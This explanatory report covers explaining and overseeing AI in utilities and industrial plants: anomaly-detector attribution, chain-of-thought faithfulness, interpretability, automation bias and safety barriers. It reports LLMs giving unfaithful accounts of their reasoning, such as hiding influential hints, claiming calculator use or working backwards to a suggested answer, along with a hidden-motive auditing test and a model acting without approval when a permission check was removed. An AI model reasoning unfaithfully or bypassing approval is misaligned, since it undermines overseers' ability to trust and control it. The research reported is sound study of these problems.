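To test an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know which component was at fault. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) uses data from two physical water systems built for research in Singapore and from a simulated chemical plant. In each case, someone had changed sensor or actuator values to imitate an attack. A stuck sensor or valve can produce similar data, so the results are also relevant to accidental faults.

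The detectors learned to predict each reading from recent ones and raised an alarm when the total error was too large. The simplest way to find the component responsible is to pick the reading with the largest error. With three types of neural network, this put the right component first in only 24–39% of detected cases, and among the top ten in 66–72%. At the moment of the alarm, SHAP did worse, placing the right component in the top 19–22% of the list on average, compared with the top 14–19% for ranking by error. In a plant with 50 components, an operator using SHAP would typically have to check about ten to find the faulty one.

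Timing explains part of the difficulty. In one case, a false reading from a chemical sensor made a water-purification unit shut down. One detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, by which time many other readings had changed in response. The explanation then had to separate one false reading from all its consequences. When the analysis instead started from the moment the fault began, LEMNA, a method related to SHAP, improved from the top 25% to the top 11% with one type of network. SHAP improved from 22% to 17%. When the alarm sounds, an operator does not know when the fault began, but an investigator can search for that moment later in the plant's data archive. Attribution may therefore be more useful to investigators than to the operators for whom vendors often advertise it.

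Accuracy also depended on the type of component. With the same network, SHAP ranked the right component in the top 6% on average for actuators with continuous settings, but in the top 28% for those that only switch on or off. Combining several methods worked better than using any one alone.

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents gave an average rating of 4.29 to a list of ten components that omitted the one at fault 5% of the time, and 1.29 to a list of two that omitted it 70% of the time. They gave a list of all 34 components an average of 2.43. These ratings suggest that people would accept a longer list if it nearly always included the component at fault, but seven responses are too few to settle how to design a display.

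Even two methods based on Shapley's formula can rank inputs differently. *ShaTS* (2025) compared ordinary SHAP with a version for data that change over time, on one of the same water systems. When a valve in the fifth stage of treatment was faulty, the new version ranked a pressure sensor in that stage highest. Ordinary SHAP ranked a flow sensor in the first stage highest, which could have sent a technician to the wrong part of the plant. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) tested medical data with artificial anomalies and found that, with one detector, one Shapley method ranked the right input first 31% of the time and another did so 86% of the time.

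No explanation method has performed best in every test. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022), an approach using integrated gradients, which follow the model's output step by step from a normal reading to the abnormal one, outperformed SHAP on building-ventilation and aircraft data. However, that approach was the paper's own proposal. Fung and colleagues also tried integrated gradients but did not include the method in their shortlist of three.

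Explanations can also be unstable. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) changed the inputs of several energy models slightly and recalculated the SHAP values. The values were stable for the fault detectors but highly sensitive for a neural network that modelled energy. If the top-ranked input changes when a temperature moves by a tenth of a degree, an operator should not rely much on the ranking. Many papers omit such checks. *ASTRO*, for example, illustrates SHAP with a chart of one confirmed attack. SHAP highlights the right sensors in that case, but a single case cannot show how often the method would fail.

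### When an LLM explains itself

An LLM can write an explanation of its own answer. Many models produce reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often resemble an engineer's working. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that option, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The explanations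 that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so operators should not assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

At a utility, the hint could be a reviewer's own guess. If a reviewer writes, "I think this line can carry 1,100 MW, can you confirm?", the assistant might produce a page of calculation that ends at 1,100 MW only because the question contained that number, so the answer would not be an independent check.

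Later results vary widely. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. That 59% is higher than Chen and colleagues' 39%, probably in part because the cues differed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

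Young also counted keywords and found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Keyword counts are rough, and three ways of judging acknowledgement on the same data gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between reasoning texts and final answers is still large enough to matter in practice. A utility that shows or stores only final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

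Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a model. They took explanations that had failed the test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, one small model mentioned a professor's hint at least once for nearly 90% of questions. The other two models stayed below 50%, and sampling more explanations barely increased mentions of hints in metadata or visual markers.

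The objection is fair about the meaning of "unfaithful", but it should not reassure a utility much. A reviewer normally reads one explanation, not 16, and an explanation that omits the deciding factor can mislead even if the rest is accurate.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them, on ordinary benchmark questions. Barez and colleagues describe how a model might miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but anyone following the written steps would get a different one. An investigator could waste days on the written error without learning how the model reached its answer.

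A faithful explanation would not guarantee a correct answer either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of faithfulness and whether answers were right. A model can accurately describe its own bad reasoning, which helps an auditor but not an operator who acts on the answer.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on these texts. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% based a central claim on the assumption that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model works. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did so. They recommend checking faithfulness separately and reporting the result, while continuing to use the reasoning for communication and monitoring. The evaluator METR is more optimistic. Its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025)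 suggest that the texts may still contain enough information to monitor models in practice. The two positions are mostly compatible, since written reasoning can reveal a problem, such as a line limit taken from the wrong document, but an explanation with no visible errors does not rule one out.

### Tracing an answer through the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculation. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons are hard to label, so they trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It contains 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given question, the researchers mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the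 original model to check whether the answer changed as they expected from the map.

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used something like a memorized table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to calculate and to describe calculations through separate processes. Claude's description came from human explanations in its training text, not from observing its own calculation.

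In a case closer to an engineering error, Claude had to work out the cosine of a large number, which it could not do directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the map showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get that answer, so it worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, however, the map matched its written reasoning. The same model can therefore describe some of its calculations accurately and invent its account of others.

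The work also helps explain some hallucinations. Claude has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude correctly answered basketball because the familiar name suppressed the default features. Those features stayed active for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, and Claude declined to name a sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a sport seemingly at random.

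The system can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact it needs. Claude recognized the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which weakened its default "can't answer" response, and then credited him with a famous paper he did not write. An assistant at a utility might fail in the same way if the name of a well-known transformer manufacturer suppressed that response, even if the model had never encountered the test limit for that unit. Nobody has tested this on utility equipment.

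Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small part of what the model did. They often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change Claude's answers. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the explanation of hallucination is incomplete.

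### Where interpretability stands in 2026

Newer tools produce text that people can read directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of models. One turns the numbers inside an LLM into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In one test, an auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The descriptions can include hallucinated details.

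Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a more practical test in *Would this change your answer?*. A good explanation should help predict what a model will do when the question changes. An AI agent read a model's answer and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal numbers, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, and this held across different agents and settings.

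Several members of the team work at Anthropic, and Karvonen helped develop another of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The main tests used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

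The simpler method of changing the input and running the model again worked well in the same study. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small program's output in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the names had misled it. A full investigation cost about $1–2. The method needs no access to the model's internals, which suits utilities that buy AI as a service. An investigator could remove the reviewer's guess of 1,100 MW from the question, ask it 30 times and see whether the assistant still gave that figure. The experiment would show whether the guess mattered in this case, but not how the model used it or whether it would matter in another.

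### Simple models, tested models and physics

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. A separate explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases are wrong. Rudin also argued that simple models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, careful work often produces a simple model that performs about as well as a complex one.

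Rudin's argument fits a transformer alarm well because temperature and gas levels are meaningful measurements, and engineers have long used simple rules to diagnose faults from dissolved gas. The argument is weaker for images, language and large streams of sensor data. A short list of rules cannot recognize a cracked insulator in a drone photograph, for example, and *The Black Box Problem* notes that simple models often miss complex patterns in these kinds of data.

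Others argue that good testing matters more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because experience and trials can show that a treatment helps without showing why. By the same reasoning, a utility could trust a fault detector that had found nearly all the faults in a long and varied trial.

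Trials are least informative about conditions they did not include. If the load forecaster that had trained only on mild winters were a simple formula, an engineer could read it:

demand = 60,000 MW + 1,000 MW × (degrees below −5 °C)

The formula has no term for heat pumps' backup heaters. An engineer who knew about the heaters could notice the omission before a storm, while testing the formula on additional mild winters would not reveal it. Although the formula is readable, its forecast for the storm would still be too low unless someone thought to check whether it included the heaters.

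A sensible utility would try both kinds of model on the same past data. If a short list of rules misses 20 of 100 faults and a neural network misses 19, the improvement is too small to justify using a model that is harder to explain. If the network misses only 5, rejecting it would leave 15 more faults undetected, so it would be better to test the network thoroughly and limit what it can do. Choosing a readable model makes the most sense when serious events are too rare to test how a model handles them.

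**Physics-informed models** are a middle course. They combine learning from data with known physical laws, often by adding a penalty during training:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × violation of the physical law

Suppose 100 MW flows into a substation and the model predicts that 93 MW flows out, with 2 MW of losses. The missing 5 MW violates the conservation of energy, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes this error. The penalty makes impossible outputs less likely but does not rule them out, especially in conditions unlike the training data. It also does not make the network interpretable. The physics-informed load forecaster described earlier still needed SHAP to explain its predictions.

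Another design uses an equation to make most of the prediction and a small neural network to correct it. For example, the equation could predict an oil temperature of 70 °C from the load and the weather, and the network, trained on the equation's past errors, could add 4 °C. If engineers cap the correction at 5 °C, the part of the model that nobody can explain can never change the prediction by more than that.

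Fung and colleagues note that detectors built on physical equations suit systems that closely follow known laws, such as power grids, and rely less on attribution to diagnose a fault. These detectors require engineers who understand the plant in detail, which is one reason utilities turn to learned models. In Communications of the ACM, the industrial-control specialist Subhash Lakshminarayana predicted that machine learning would inevitably replace the older detectors because it is better at spotting abnormal patterns, but called its lack of explanations a major barrier to real use. An equation can also be wrong, for instance if it omits a radiator that a crew has added. An engineer can find that error by comparing the equation with the equipment, but cannot check a neural network's weights in this way.

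## Can human operators catch AI errors in time?

Utilities often deal with models they cannot fully check by keeping a "human in the loop", someone who can reject the AI's output or reverse its effects. This works only if that person has enough time, information that does not come from the AI, the competence to judge the output, the authority to overrule it and a reason to doubt it. Two cases at a waterworks show how much these can differ:

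| What the person needs | Advice to replace a pump bearing next month | A command that closes a valve within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks | Seconds, if any |
| Independent information | A technician can measure the vibration by hand | Only what is already on the screen |
| Competence | Knowing how a worn bearing sounds | Knowing how to run the process manually |
| Authority | Permission to postpone the job | Permission to override at once, without asking |
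| A reason to doubt | Records show that the bearing is new | Another sensor disagrees |

The time operators have to catch an AI error depends on how soon it causes damage, which may be well after the command takes effect. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops the pump that fills a town's tank. If the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres above its minimum and the town uses 200 an hour, operators have five hours to notice. If the system instead suddenly shuts a valve on a long, full pipeline, the pressure surge can burst the pipe before anyone has read the alarm.

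The time available to catch AI errors can be short even in office work. Before the California ISO began using Genie, its AI outage tool, analysts spent an average of about three and a half minutes on each request, which is enough time to open a source document but not to repeat a study.

Software can at least require an operator's approval before an AI acts. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an LLM assistant on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. The LLM could propose actions, but separate code blocked any with outside effects until an operator approved them. The block held in all 1,416 runs across four LLMs. Without it, one of those models went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that called for approval. However, the benchmark did not test whether a busy operator would refuse a bad proposal.

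### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a utility monitors 1,000 transformers, and on an average day one of them has a real fault. Its detector finds 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy transformers. In 100 days, or 100,000 asset-days, it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
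| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, which is about 4.5%, or one in 22. In general,

share of alarms that are right = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of asset-days with a fault, s is the share of faults the detector finds, and f is the share of healthy days on which it raises an alarm. The vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, although a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

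Finding more faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector found 99% of faults, that share would be 4.7%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of healthy days would instead raise it to 49%. A buyer should therefore ask about false alarms at least as carefully as about missed faults. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise advise operators to learn how a system's false positives compare with the rate of real events.

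The utility in this example gets about 21 alarms a day, 20 of them false. If each takes half an hour to check, staff spend more than ten hours a day checking transformers, most of which are healthy. They also have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. If they respond by checking only half the alarms, chosen at random, they will find 47.5% of the faults instead of 95%, even though the detector has not changed.

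### When the system is nearly always right

When a system is very reliable, most checks will seem like wasted effort. If an assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and a reviewer checks 20 answers a day, the reviewer will go ten working weeks between errors on average. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to follow wrong advice or, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* points out, to do nothing because the system has given no warning.

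One of the largest measured effects comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience gave only partial protection. The exact figures do not transfer to utilities, which would probably abandon a tool with that many errors.

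Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. Control-room operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so results from online workers probably exaggerate how often operators would accept a wrong answer. Given the mammography result, however, they may not be immune.

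The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a utility's software accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it, operators will probably let more errors through. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure also leads people to accept more AI errors, and says the effect may depend on the task.

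### What simulator studies found

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed aircraft in a simulator. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft that might come too close together and left the decision to the student. For the others, it moved the aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

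Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed than students using a less automated version, a difference of slightly under half a standard deviation. Both groups eventually resolved about the same number of these conflicts. A 12-second delay would not matter when planning next month's maintenance, but it could use up all the time an operator has to stop a bad control action. However, students using the less automated version intervened more often when no conflict existed.

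Workload mattered in both groups. For each one-point rise in a student's workload on a ten-point scale, compared with that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75, and the corresponding factor for fatigue was 1.40. False alarms can therefore do more than waste time, because a tired, overloaded operator is less likely to notice what the AI has missed. Higher trust was associated with more catches in this study but with slower responses in an earlier study by the same researchers. These mixed results give utilities no clear reason to conclude that distrustful operators are safer.

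Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a setting closer to a real control room in *Managing the unexpected*. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant during three faults. One group had no special support. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had that system and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI tool that detected the fault early and listed the recovery steps.

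In the two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures. In the third, cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Alarm filtering reduced errors in that fault compared with no support (p = 0.034), but the AI did not measurably reduce them. The groups had only 21 to 23 members in the analysis, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. The filtering result is also tentative, because it was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, it seems sensible to invest in help with alarms before buying an AI adviser.

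*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulation of steam-generator control at a nuclear plant, overall results were best with high automation and a mode it calls "consensual operation". However, a design can perform well overall even if operators respond slowly when the automation fails.

### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

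An explanation could give an operator a reason to doubt a wrong answer, or it could make that answer more convincing. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) studied this with 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses, who rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. Some had an AI prediction of an emergency, some had annotations that highlighted relevant data, and some had both. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Many of the misleading predictions concerned patients whom nurses without AI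 had assessed easily.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer, automatically updated review, found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its advice.

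Feedback may account for part of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review and noted whether participants learned the right answer after each case. They measured how far a person working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

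| Participants received | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The positive result is uncertain, and because no study varied feedback within a single experiment, other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The pattern is still plausible, because people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong. Maintenance staff often do not find out. If a crew replaces a bearing because a model predicted failure, nobody will know whether the model was right unless someone inspects the old bearing.

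Recent experiments suggest that explanations of AI advice bring modest gains but don't reliably expose errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, incorrect explanations did harm even when the advice was correct. Participants performed worse with the AI and afterwards had a poorer grasp of how to do the task themselves. LLMs sometimes invent accounts of their own calculations, so a trainee operator who learns from them could pick up a wrong method along with a right answer.

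Some evidence supports showing operators how confident an AI is. Participants in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) classified 82.5% of cases correctly when they received an AI's decision with an explanation of its confidence, compared with 78.0% among people with no AI, though part of that gain probably came from seeing the decision itself. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists who could see how uncertain an AI was adjusted their trust more from case to case. Such displays are useful only if the confidence they show is accurate. The load forecaster that showed a margin of 1,000 MW during an unfamiliar winter storm would have reassured operators when they had good reason to worry.

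### Skills that fade

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the system and take over when it fails, but even a motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

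Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Someone who controls a process every day learns how quickly it responds and what usually happens next, but loses some of that knowledge after months of only watching. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

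Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

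Pilots are a closer comparison to control-room operators. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognizing failed instruments. If operators lose skills in the same way, they may still be able to open a valve by hand but no longer know which one to open.

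### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Independent sensor checks** have the clearest rationale. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Suppose the utility with 1,000 transformers follows each alarm with a second test that is as accurate as the detector but makes its errors independently. The second test confirms about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only about 40 of the 1,998 false ones. About 69% of confirmed alarms are therefore real, compared with 4.5% of all alarms before the check. However, the utility now misses about ten faults in 100 instead of five. Most of the benefit disappears if the second test uses the same faulty sensor as the first.

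**Deciding before seeing the advice** has some experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 online volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. These results may not apply to operators choosing switching sequences, which is a very different task. Deciding first also takes time, and it can't work for an alarm meant to point out something nobody has noticed. A utility could reserve it for a few decisions with serious consequences, such as approving the outage of a major line.

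A weaker safeguard is to offer operators several choices. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room. The tool presents different plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the choice to the operators. Operators can compare the plans, but all of them may rely on the same wrong input.

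**Drills without AI** follow from Bainbridge's argument. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. The pilot study implies that drills should cover diagnosis and planning as well as handling the controls. It is much less clear how often operators need these drills. A utility could find out by timing a manual recovery soon after training and again three and six months later.

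Drills can also include wrong advice. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners examine, then tell the screeners whether they found them. A utility could do the same with false line limits in a simulator. Reviewers would get the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important, and managers would learn how many errors reviewers miss. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) also supports teaching operators where a particular system tends to fail. The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025), but a general warning does not help an operator identify which answers to doubt.

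Under ISA-18.2, the US alarm-management standard, about 150 alarms a day per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most one person can manage. These figures are rules of thumb, not thresholds from experiments. The transformer detector's 21 alarms a day would use 14% of the lower figure, and seven such detectors would use nearly all of it, leaving little room for the plant's ordinary alarms. A utility also needs a limit on short bursts, because a daily average can hide a flood of 100 alarms in ten minutes. It may have to remove or combine old alarms to make room for a new detector.

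### When people and AI do better together

Human oversight is often worthwhile. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people working with AI performed on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The same pattern appears in baggage screening, where both novices and experts are often less accurate with AI than the AI is by itself, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*.

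The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study in which the AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
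| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. An experienced technician who knows about the pump's unrecorded bypass pipe is like the bird experts. A junior reviewer who signs off forecasts from a model that is usually more accurate than they are may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the junior reviewer's.

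A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping, because average accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, two of which would destroy a transformer. With a reviewer, the total rises to 30, but the reviewer catches those two. Accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, yet the utility is better off. To know whether its reviewers catch dangerous errors, the utility has to test them on those errors specifically.

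Dividing the work between people and AI may suit people better than asking them to approve everything the AI produces. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations was not statistically significant. *AutoAnalysis* has since found a significant link between dividing the work and better joint results, but this does not prove that the division caused the improvement. At a waterworks, AI could scan thousands of vibration readings overnight, and technicians could then inspect the ten pumps it ranks as most worn and a few it rates as healthy.

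## How can a plant stay safe when its AI is wrong?

Operators miss some AI errors, and they have no time to check a controller that acts within seconds. Engineers therefore try to design plants that stay safe even when the AI is wrong. They assume that the model will one day send the worst output it can, and ask what would stop that output from doing harm. If the plant is protected only by that output being unlikely, it needs another barrier. Engineers can often check a plant's protection more easily than the model's accuracy, because protection depends mostly on pumps, valves and wiring that they can inspect.

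### Barriers between a model and the equipment

The strictest barrier is read-only access. The model receives copies of plant data through a one-way link, which carries data out of the control network but lets nothing back in. This is enough for a model that predicts bearing failures. The model cannot operate valves or other equipment directly, but its errors can still mislead the people who read its output.

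Even when an AI only gives advice, its errors can reach the equipment through a person who acts on them, but software can reduce that risk. In the simulated Greek control room described in the previous section, the LLM could only choose from nine approved tools, and separate code checked the details of each request. When Mylonas and colleagues switched that check off, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through. The code also copied the numbers in each answer from the tools' results. With all these controls removed, only 39% of the same model's answers had numbers that the results fully supported. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, so leaving them out would save little time.

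However, the code could not check whether a valid proposal was the right one. In three of 590 runs, the operator's request named two power lines and the LLM's proposal included only one. The code held the proposal for approval, as it should, but only an attentive operator would have noticed the missing line.

In closed-loop use, no operator checks the AI's commands before they take effect, so limits on those commands become more important. The local controller can refuse any setting outside a fixed range and restrict how fast a setting changes. Behind it, a separate safety instrumented system takes no commands from the AI. The plant also needs a fallback for when someone disconnects the AI, usually the conventional controller that the AI replaced, with manual operation as a last resort. The AI must not be able to change any of these protections, because an agent with permission to edit the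 allowed range can also remove it.

### A chlorine target of 11 mg/L, and one of 0.6

*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) proposes neural networks that would control chlorine injections using measurements of concentration and flow. In a simpler example with invented settings, an AI recommends a chlorine target for the water leaving a treatment works, and software passes the recommendation to the dosing controller. The current target of 1.1 milligrams per litre (mg/L) is right for today, but the AI misplaces the decimal point and recommends 11 mg/L. US rules limit the annual average to 4 mg/L.

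The table shows how four layers would respond to this error and to a less obvious one, a target of 0.6 mg/L. For the 11 mg/L error, the last three rows assume that the range check is missing.

| Layer | Setting | AI advises 11 mg/L | AI advises 0.6 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Accepts 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L | Rejects it and keeps 1.1 | Accepts it |
| Rate limit | At most 0.2 mg/L per hour | Stretches the rise over 49.5 hours | Target reaches 0.6 after 2.5 hours |
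| Independent analyser | Alarm below 0.4 or above 2.5 mg/L | Alarm after 7 hours | No alarm |
| Shutdown trip | Stops the flow below 0.3 or above 3.5 mg/L | Stops the flow after 12 hours | No trip |

The range check alone stops the 11 mg/L target. Without it, the rate limit gives operators five hours between the alarm and the trip. If the rate limit were missing too, the concentration could pass both the alarm and trip levels within minutes, and the trip might be the only layer fast enough to help.

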